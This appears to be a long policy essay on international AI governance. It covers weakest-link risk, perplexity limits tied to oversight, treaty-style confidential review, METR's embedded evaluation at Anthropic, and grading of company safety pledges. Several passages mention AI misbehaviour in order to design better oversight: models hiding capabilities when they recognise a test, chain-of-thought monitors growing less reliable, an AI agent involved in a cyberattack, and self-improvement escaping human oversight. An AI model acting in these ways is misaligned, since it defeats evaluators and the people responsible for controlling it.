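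Suppose ten states each host one developer. Nine pledge a 95 per cent cut in the yearly chance that their developer causes a catastrophe, and the tenth pledges a 5 per cent cut. All ten keep their pledges. The average cut is 86 per cent, but the effect on total risk depends on how the dangers combine.

| How the dangers combine | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
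| Ten independent accidents, each with a 2% chance | 18.3% | 2.8% | 85% |
| Ten independent accidents: 5% for the tenth developer, 0.1% for each of the others | 5.9% | 4.8% | 18% |
| A thief steals a dangerous model from the least protected developer, with a 2% chance of success | 2% | 1.9% | 5% |

AI risks can add up much as emissions do, as in the first row. But the other rows describe frontier AI better, because a few developers are well ahead of the rest and thieves can choose their targets. In those rows, a stocktake that reported the average pledge would show an 86 per cent improvement when the danger had barely changed.

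The stocktake would be more useful if it reported the weakest safeguards among all the developers that matter. This would be politically awkward because the collective result in a weakest-link problem is one state's result, and everyone would know which state it was. The Paris stocktake, by contrast, does not single out any government.

### Four candidate goals

The closest equivalent to a temperature limit would be a maximum probability of catastrophe, such as 0.1 per cent a year. Nuclear regulators use targets of this kind, which engineers check by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no such failure rates. A clean record would not help much either, because one developer would have to operate for about 3,000 years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its risk was below 0.1 per cent a year. Ten developers together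 would need about 300 years, and their models would have to stay the same throughout. Until someone finds a better way to estimate the risk, each government could choose whichever expert estimate suited it.

Red lines avoid the need for a probability, because governments would agree only that certain things must not happen, such as the catastrophes on Wagman's list. Such limits suit a weakest-link problem because every state has to respect them. Governments have already promised to define similar limits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union undertook to identify the point at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without proper safeguards. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. The ministers meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but its declaration set no thresholds, and the United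 States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still asking the UN Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Total computation would be a poor guide to the danger, even though governments could add it up and divide a global limit among themselves, as with a carbon budget. One training run of 10^27 operations uses as much computation as a hundred runs of 10^25, but would probably produce a much more capable model than any of them. A limit would therefore have to apply to the largest run, or to what developers use their computing power for.

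Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, take the latter approach. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, auditors would verify this, and research to make models more capable could use no more than 15 per cent. In their sample disclosure, such research takes 64 per cent. They estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable. A percentage cap also allows more of this research as companies grow. If the company in the example quadrupled its computing power in a year, 15 per cent of the new total would be nearly as much as 64 per cent of the old one, though still far less than the company would have used without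 a cap.

### Limits that hold until oversight improves

The newest candidate for a collective goal comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become and promise not to cross them until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone for crossing those limits could be a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* quotes him as saying that developers can rely on this method less and less.

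Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln *p*, and its log-perplexity is the average error over a long text. At a log-perplexity of 0.7, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A lower value means a better model. He expects more transformative capabilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 on OpenAI's test, although he does not know what they will be.

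Unlike a ceiling on training compute, a perplexity limit would not loosen as training methods became more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He sees drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit but welcomes shared measures because he wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight.

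Companies do not yet measure perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total error of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. They would score 0.70 and 0.56, and a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. This is easy to adjust for, as OpenAI staff replied, because reviewers could divide the total error by the number of characters instead.

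Zach Stein-Perlman's objections, in a comment on the same post, are harder to answer. A developer could make its model worse at predicting text without losing much of the ability it cares about. Perplexity also measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a developer could respect the limit and keep improving the model afterwards. Researchers would keep finding better methods during a pause, and a rival that stole those methods could end the pause. Nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on this first stage of training alone would be inadequate, though he thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other measures.

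Even so, Pachocki's proposal has the best structure of the four. It sets one limit for everyone, which suits a weakest-link problem, and it links that limit to the state of oversight, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A treaty could keep this structure and use other measurements alongside perplexity, as he suggests. The weak point is the milestone for lifting the limit. If companies decide for themselves when their monitoring is good enough, they can lift the limit whenever they want.

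### Could a goal without a number be enough?

The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but its parties did not adopt a temperature limit until 2010. In the meantime, they still wrote reports and set up reviews. The numerical goals that followed did not prevent a large gap between what countries pledged and what was needed. If numerical goals have achieved so little for the climate, AI negotiators should perhaps not wait years to agree on one.

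A weakest-link problem also needs less arithmetic, because reviewers would only have to find out whether any developer had fallen below an acceptable standard. At the Security Council, Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Governments could adopt that as their common goal. A stocktake could then count the frontier systems for which outside experts had not accepted such evidence, with a target of zero. Nobody would have to agree on the chance of disaster, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments with students suggest that an invented threshold would not inspire much cooperation anyway.

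But governments can disagree about whether they have met a qualitative goal. "Strong evidence" could mean a month of hostile testing or a letter from the company. The International Court of Justice was able to set a legal standard for climate plans partly because the parties had agreed on a numerical goal of 1.5°C. A qualitative goal is good enough to begin with if the treaty lists what the evidence must include and has someone outside the company judge it. It would show whether developers met a minimum standard, but not how much more restraint was needed.

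### Who would take stock

The United Nations already has two bodies that resemble parts of the international climate regime. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. The panel produces a yearly summary of the evidence, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Military uses of AI are outside its scope. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most cited researchers, is a co-chair. The United States voted against appointing the members.

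The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart. It held its two-day first session in Geneva in July 2026, and its co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. Protecting children was a recurring theme at that session. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes every country's ability to take part on equal terms as both the Dialogue's main strength and its main difficulty. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority topics, which is still far short of judging whether national pledges are sufficient.

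The two bodies could carry out something like a stocktake, with the Panel assessing the evidence and the Dialogue discussing it. Neither yet has pledges to assess or a common goal to assess them against. Because military uses are excluded, the stocktake would also miss some of the systems that rival governments worry about most. A panel that depends on published research would know little about models that companies keep private.

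Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for some of the missing parts. Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting incidents, while Amodei wants evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. OpenAI has also promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A smaller technical body of national AI security institutes could do this work more easily than 40 independent scientists, since governments can give their own institutes access to models and secrets. It could report to the Dialogue, so that countries without frontier developers would still hear the results.

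### Five years is too long

A five-year cycle suits the climate fairly well. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The carbon budget figures give almost the same answer, since five years of emissions at 42 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, with 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, add 0.095°C. A late stocktake does harm, but the climate is still much like the one governments had in mind when they made their pledges.

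AI progress is faster, and its speed can change suddenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

If governments had made a five-year pledge in 2025 on the assumption that the old rate would continue, they would have expected log-perplexity to fall by 0.11 by 2030. At the new rate, that fall takes eight and a half months. Models would pass through Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, instead of eleven months at the old rate. The new rate cannot last five years, because log-perplexity would fall by 0.78, which would take it below zero, and that is impossible. But nobody knows when the rate will slow, so a longer cycle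 would not be safe just because it must.

In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects any AI standard to need revision within a year or two. A stocktake would therefore have to happen at least once a year to be useful. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes several years over each assessment, so in 2023 Forster and colleagues began publishing the main climate indicators every year using the same methods. AI reviewers could likewise publish a short list of indicators each year, such as the best perplexity on a common text, the largest training run, the number of serious incidents and the reliability of monitoring tools. Governments could leave longer reports for every second or third year.

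An annual meeting would still come too late for some events. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent was involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A stocktake attached to the Global Dialogue would next take place ten months later. Treaties can provide for extra meetings, but these are often slow as well. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety did not hold their extra meeting on the Fukushima accident until August 2012, 17 months after it happened.

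An AI treaty could automatically trigger a review when a serious incident occurred, monitoring tools began to fail, or a developer planned a training run likely to cross a common limit. Developers would have to give notice of such runs before training starts. The host government might deny that anything had happened, so the technical body or a few other members should also be able to call a review.

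What developers may do during the review matters even more than how fast the review is. A government gains by dragging out the discussion if its developers can continue training in the meantime, but it has a reason to cooperate quickly if the limit stays in force until the reviewers finish.

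## Expert review of reports that contain secrets

Reviewers can tell whether a government has kept a national AI commitment only if its report contains details, and many of those details are valuable or dangerous. If a developer explains how it trained a model, its competitors can copy the method. A list of its security weaknesses helps thieves, and the full record of a test for biological misuse may include instructions that a terrorist would want. A government that describes its military models shows its rivals what those models can do. But a report without any of this may contain little except assurances.

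Governments could still publish part of the information on most subjects. One plausible division looks like this:

| Subject | Safe to publish | For reviewers only | Likely to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Size of the largest run, to the nearest power of ten | Chips, hours and operations for each run | Training methods and data |
| Biological tests | Which models, when and by whom | Scores, testing methods and a sample of the answers | Answers that would help someone make a pathogen |
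| Security | The standard that developers follow, and weaknesses they have fixed | Weaknesses they have not fixed, in outline | Network plans, access keys and model weights |
| Military use | Whether the pledge covers it | Perhaps the number of chips outside the pledge | The models and their capabilities |

An expert who saw only the published information could notice that a report contradicted itself but could seldom tell whether it was true. A review's value therefore depends on the unpublished details that reviewers see and on who the reviewers are.

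### How treaty reviewers handle secrets

Under the Paris Agreement, states can hide individual figures inside totals. If a country has only one factory that makes a certain gas, for example, the country's emissions figure for that gas could reveal the factory's output. UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018) allows the government to enter "C" for confidential instead, or to combine figures to protect business and military information.

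The climate secretariat and the state agree on the dates of a review week at least 14 weeks ahead. The secretariat picks the team from a list of experts, most of them nominated by governments. The team should send its first questions four weeks before the review week, and the state should try to answer any request within two weeks. The experts can visit the country only with its consent. They send a draft report within two months, and the state then has up to a month to comment. The final report is public, but the experts must keep secret whatever the state has marked confidential, even after the review ends. They may not judge whether the state's domestic policies are adequate.

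Missing figures do limited harm in a climate report because reviewers have another way to check the total. Under the guidelines, each state should compare its reported emissions from burning fuel with a separate estimate based on its fuel supply. If a government left out a coal power station, the two figures would differ and it would have to explain the gap. Reviewers of AI reports have no such check, because a country's total stock of chips doesn't show how developers used them.

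The Convention on Nuclear Safety keeps the discussion secret instead. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), each government uploads its report to a restricted database seven and a half months before the review meeting. Other governments post questions at least four months before the meeting, and the state replies in writing a month before it. A group of countries then discusses the report and agrees on a written review. Only member governments may attend the session or read the review. The public gets a summary that names no country, along with each national report unless its government objects. Governments have become less secretive over time, and World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* describes the first time every party made its report public.

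Closed sessions may encourage regulators to admit problems. But a group can record a weakness only by consensus, so the state under review, which is a member of the group, can block the finding. Nobody inspects the plants, so a false statement will go uncorrected unless another government already knows it is false.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government that suspects another of cheating can name a site and ask outside inspectors to check it, which is called a *challenge inspection*. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires that the inspected state get at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the team reaches the country. The team cannot include nationals of either government. The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much of the site the team will see, but the state must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The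 inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the inspected state agrees.

This negotiation is called *managed access*. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to checking for particular banned or controlled chemicals, so that inspectors learn nothing else about a company's products. It can also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of showing them every building. But it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that anything it hides is innocent. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* likewise lets states protect their secrets during any inspection under the convention, provided that they still demonstrate compliance.

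After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the report gives the findings in general terms and states how much access the inspectors had. The convention's technical secretariat keeps the sensitive details. The inspected state can ask it to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the secretariat decides whether to do so.

Managed access is the best model for AI, though its strictest form, the challenge inspection, is untested. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, and American law allows the president to refuse one on national security grounds. But routine inspections are common, and the United States and China accept them at declared sites, including commercial plants. On these visits, inspectors can question staff and read records after a briefing of up to three hours, according to NACWC, India's national authority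 for the convention. States also see the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors in advance and can reject individuals.

### What AI evaluators can see and publish

Government testing of AI models has mostly depended on the developers' consent. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse and versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI described these weaknesses without explaining how to exploit them. The institutes also publish some results but leave out details that could help an attacker. In May 2024 the British institute reported results for five models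 without naming them. The detailed testing agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much influence a company has over what is published.

A company can also stop cooperating. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same article reports that organisations on the left and right were asking the Trump administration to publish its framework for AI security. An executive order in June 2026 had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If the rules are secret, foreign reviewers cannot judge what it means when the United States says a model has "passed".

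The laws of California and New York leave publication largely to the developers, who may redact trade secrets and security details. California makes them describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the public version. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois went further in July 2026, with what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so nobody knows yet how much the auditors will see.

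The most ambitious plan came from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access like an employee's who would check its safety practices, report incidents and assess models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving this access in October.

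METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, mainly from documents. In a 2025 pilot, METR read unredacted drafts and sample data and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, but could not publish the answers. METR doubted that these methods would work against a developer trying to game the review. It was still able to disagree with the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

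The larger assessment that followed covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, benchmarks, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

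Press reports differed on who would control the results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could require redactions. Both were right. METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators had secured the right to disclose the removals, and they included a table of the kinds of evidence they could and could not discuss.

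Their access still let the reviewers see what no outsider could have, that Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private one, though not false. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

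Outsiders cannot repeat METR's work. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report. White conceded that this makes the findings hard to verify.

Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The comparison with banks is generous, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

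Access also varies between companies. Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### One claim under review

A government might report that its developers released ten frontier models last year and tested all of them for biological misuse before release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building reviews around specific claims like this, which evaluators can try to verify or disprove. The claim could be false in at least four ways, each with different evidence against it.

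| What really happened | Documents alone | Interviews | Direct testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested one of the ten models | A test report is missing, or someone has forged it | The supposed testers cannot describe their work | No evidence either way |
| The test took place after release | The dates show it, unless someone altered them | Staff may remember the order of events | No evidence either way |
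| The developer tested a weaker version | The records identify a different file | Engineers may mention it | Reviewers get much higher scores |
| The report omits an eleventh model | No sign of it without computing or sales records | An employee may reveal it | Reviewers don't know to ask for it |

Reviewers could check a lot from documents if developers kept the right ones. A developer can compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each version of a model. If it sent the hash and the test results to the reviewers before release, they could later confirm which version the results referred to without seeing the model, and nobody could backdate the test. Without such a record, a developer could quickly fabricate a convincing test report.

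Interviews are better at exposing a test that existed only on paper or that nobody took seriously. Reviewers could ask the testers separately how they chose the questions, what surprised them, and who saw the results before the launch. People find it hard to invent consistent answers to such questions. But METR conducted its interviews at a company that had invited it in. If a government had ordered the deception, an employee with an official in the room would have a strong reason to repeat the report's claims.

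Direct testing shows what a model can do now, so it can reveal that a developer understated the danger. If the report gives a score of 20 per cent on a set of hard virology questions and the reviewers measure 60 per cent, the developer may have tested a different version or made little effort, or the reviewers may have used better methods. A model that recognises a test may hide its abilities from both the developer and the reviewers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this limit and also points out that tests of a finished model miss whatever went wrong while the company was using it internally.

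Reviewers could do much of this without reading all the dangerous material. Suppose the developer recorded 1,000 answers and altered 50 of them to make the model look safer. If reviewers chose 60 answers at random and could recognise an altered one by comparing it with the original log, their chance of finding at least one would be about

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The other 940 answers could stay sealed. This method samples test results at random, as chemical inspectors do with buildings. It works only on records that the developer has declared, so it would not find the undeclared eleventh model.

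### What the United States and China might accept

The United States and China already answer each other's questions under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and both would probably accept a similar review for AI. Reviewers would catch missing test reports and contradictory dates, but a government with time to prepare could lie without much risk.

Embedding evaluators from the other country is not feasible for now. Anthropic would not show its evidence to a committee of an allied parliament, so it would hardly show it to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies have just as much to protect. The two governments could exclude each other's nationals, as in a challenge inspection, but many of the people who understand frontier models well enough work for American or Chinese developers. According to ABC News, Amodei expects it to be harder to agree on joint testing before release than on a ban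 on a few obviously dangerous uses.

A narrower inspection might get past these objections. Experts from third countries could bring a sealed set of questions to the developer's site and put them to the model on a computer with no outside connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes similar isolation for outside evaluators' cyber tests, which have no internet access by default. Only a result such as "above the agreed limit" or "below the agreed limit" would leave the building, so the inspection would reveal little about how the developer built the model. To check that the developer had not substituted a weaker model, the experts could put harmless questions to both the isolated model and the public version and compare the answers.

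Outsiders can test some Chinese models without an inspection, because the developers publish the weights. The American institute evaluated DeepSeek's models this way in September 2025, without the company's help. It could measure what the models do, but it could not determine whether DeepSeek had tested them before release.

A review on these terms could probably detect a false claim about what a public model can do. It would have a fair chance of exposing a company that had deceived its own government, since that government's institute would have reason to help. It would probably miss a model that a government had deliberately left out of its report, such as one in a military data centre or one that a company used only for its own research. Those are also the models most likely to be more capable than any public model.

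The treaty could at least prevent a government from presenting a refusal to share records as a clean result. Reviewers could publish how much access they had, as chemical inspectors must, and identify which conclusions rested on evidence they could not show, as METR did for its redactions. A government that withheld records would then have to offer other evidence or let everyone see that reviewers could not confirm its claim.

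## The record of AI company pledges

No treaty yet requires countries to make AI commitments, so nobody has reviewed any. But AI companies have been making safety pledges since 2023, and outsiders have graded several rounds of them. A company can publish the document it promised and not follow it, or follow it without giving up anything valuable. A pledge restrains a company only if the company gives up something valuable to keep it, and graders have the least information about that.

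### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

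The first version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed just behind the leader could have signed it without ever building a model it covered. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version set up a way to check what the companies did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the missing review in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works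 with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The scores for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
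| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies have to do this to sell their models. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies got zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The study therefore measures disclosure better than conduct. The scoring is also generous in places, because many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images when they did not make any.

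The companies closest to the frontier did best. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten. This looks encouraging for a treaty that depends on a few leading developers, though their pledges may not have caused the high scores. The July 2023 signatories also scored 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the September ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Von Stein raised the same doubt about countries that signed up to the International Monetary Fund's rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should require companies to report what they did, partly to show whether signing changed anything.

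### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The next round of pledges came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

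The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) closely resembled the Paris Agreement in design, because the companies accepted a common procedure and set their own thresholds. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the commitments carried no expectation that each new framework would be stricter than the last. A company's approach "may evolve" as long as the company publicly explains the change.

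When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked what the companies had published and rated six as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as non-compliant. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. More than a third of the companies had therefore missed the easiest part of the pledge, and the commitments included no penalty for that.

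It is harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rated some frameworks as substantially implemented in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), but it relied on the companies' own survey answers. It could not determine how far companies had implemented others.

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on their overall conduct, whatever they have pledged. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which covers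 work on keeping control of advanced AI.

The reviewers relied mainly on public information and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four companies did not respond to the survey, including all three that failed. Those three may have had little to report, or not responding may have lowered their grades. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit its approach to developing AI. Both Mistral and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, so signing was a poor predictor of a company's later grade.

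### Reporting to the OECD and to Beijing

In October 2023 the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. Its 11 commitments cover areas such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and transparency. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

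Readers can compare the answers question by question, which they could not easily do with the Seoul frameworks. But the OECD does not verify or score the answers. Unlike a country facing the OECD's bribery reviewers, an AI company is assessed only in the report it writes about itself. The Hiroshima framework is evidence that leading companies will fill in a common form, but it provides no compliance rate to compare with the one Wang and colleagues calculated.

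Chinese companies made a separate set of pledges in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) counts 17 signatories, including DeepSeek. Only Zhipu had also signed in Seoul. The Chinese text is similar to the Seoul text and in places identical. Like the Seoul signatories, the Chinese companies promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about capabilities and limitations, and set up internal safety organisations. They added detailed commitments on data security and a promise to take precautions with open-source models.

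Unlike the Chinese text, the Seoul commitments focus on setting red lines and deciding what to do when a model reaches them. The Chinese companies did not adopt this part of the Seoul pledge, which might have required them to forgo a model. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to show its support for AI.

But the Chinese pledge has stronger government backing. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and a think tank under the ministry announced it. The alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 later became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that ignores the 2024 pledge may therefore worry more about the ministry than about a foreign index, but foreigners cannot see how closely the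 ministry is checking compliance.

### The White House accord of 2026

The newest pledge is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. President Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also promised evaluations by outsiders and reviews by an independent board committee.

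Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced any way of enforcing it. The text does refer vaguely to future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on the first ones with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

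| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | Whether the company has published one |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
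| 31 January 2027 | *Aim* to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether it met, if the company announces it |

All of these are procedural duties, and no deadline applies to the auditors' findings. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to keep models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways". A company could meet every deadline with an auditor that looks only at paperwork. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes some of the choices in setting up an audit. The auditors might examine a model's dangerous capabilities, the security of its weights or the board's decisions, and the company has to decide how often.

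Wheeler (2026) in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* considers it in many ways a positive step but sees unanswered questions. One of them, raised by Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is who audits the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI audits, but the problem is real, since companies that choose and pay their own auditors can avoid strict ones.

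### When companies gave something up

None of these reviews estimated what companies would have built or sold without their pledges. The evidence that pledges restrained companies therefore comes from a few individual decisions, and a pledge is only one possible explanation for each.

The best early case is Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, made after employees protested against a Pentagon project called Maven. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract. Google may therefore have given up only a contract it was unlikely to win. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google removed the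 promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

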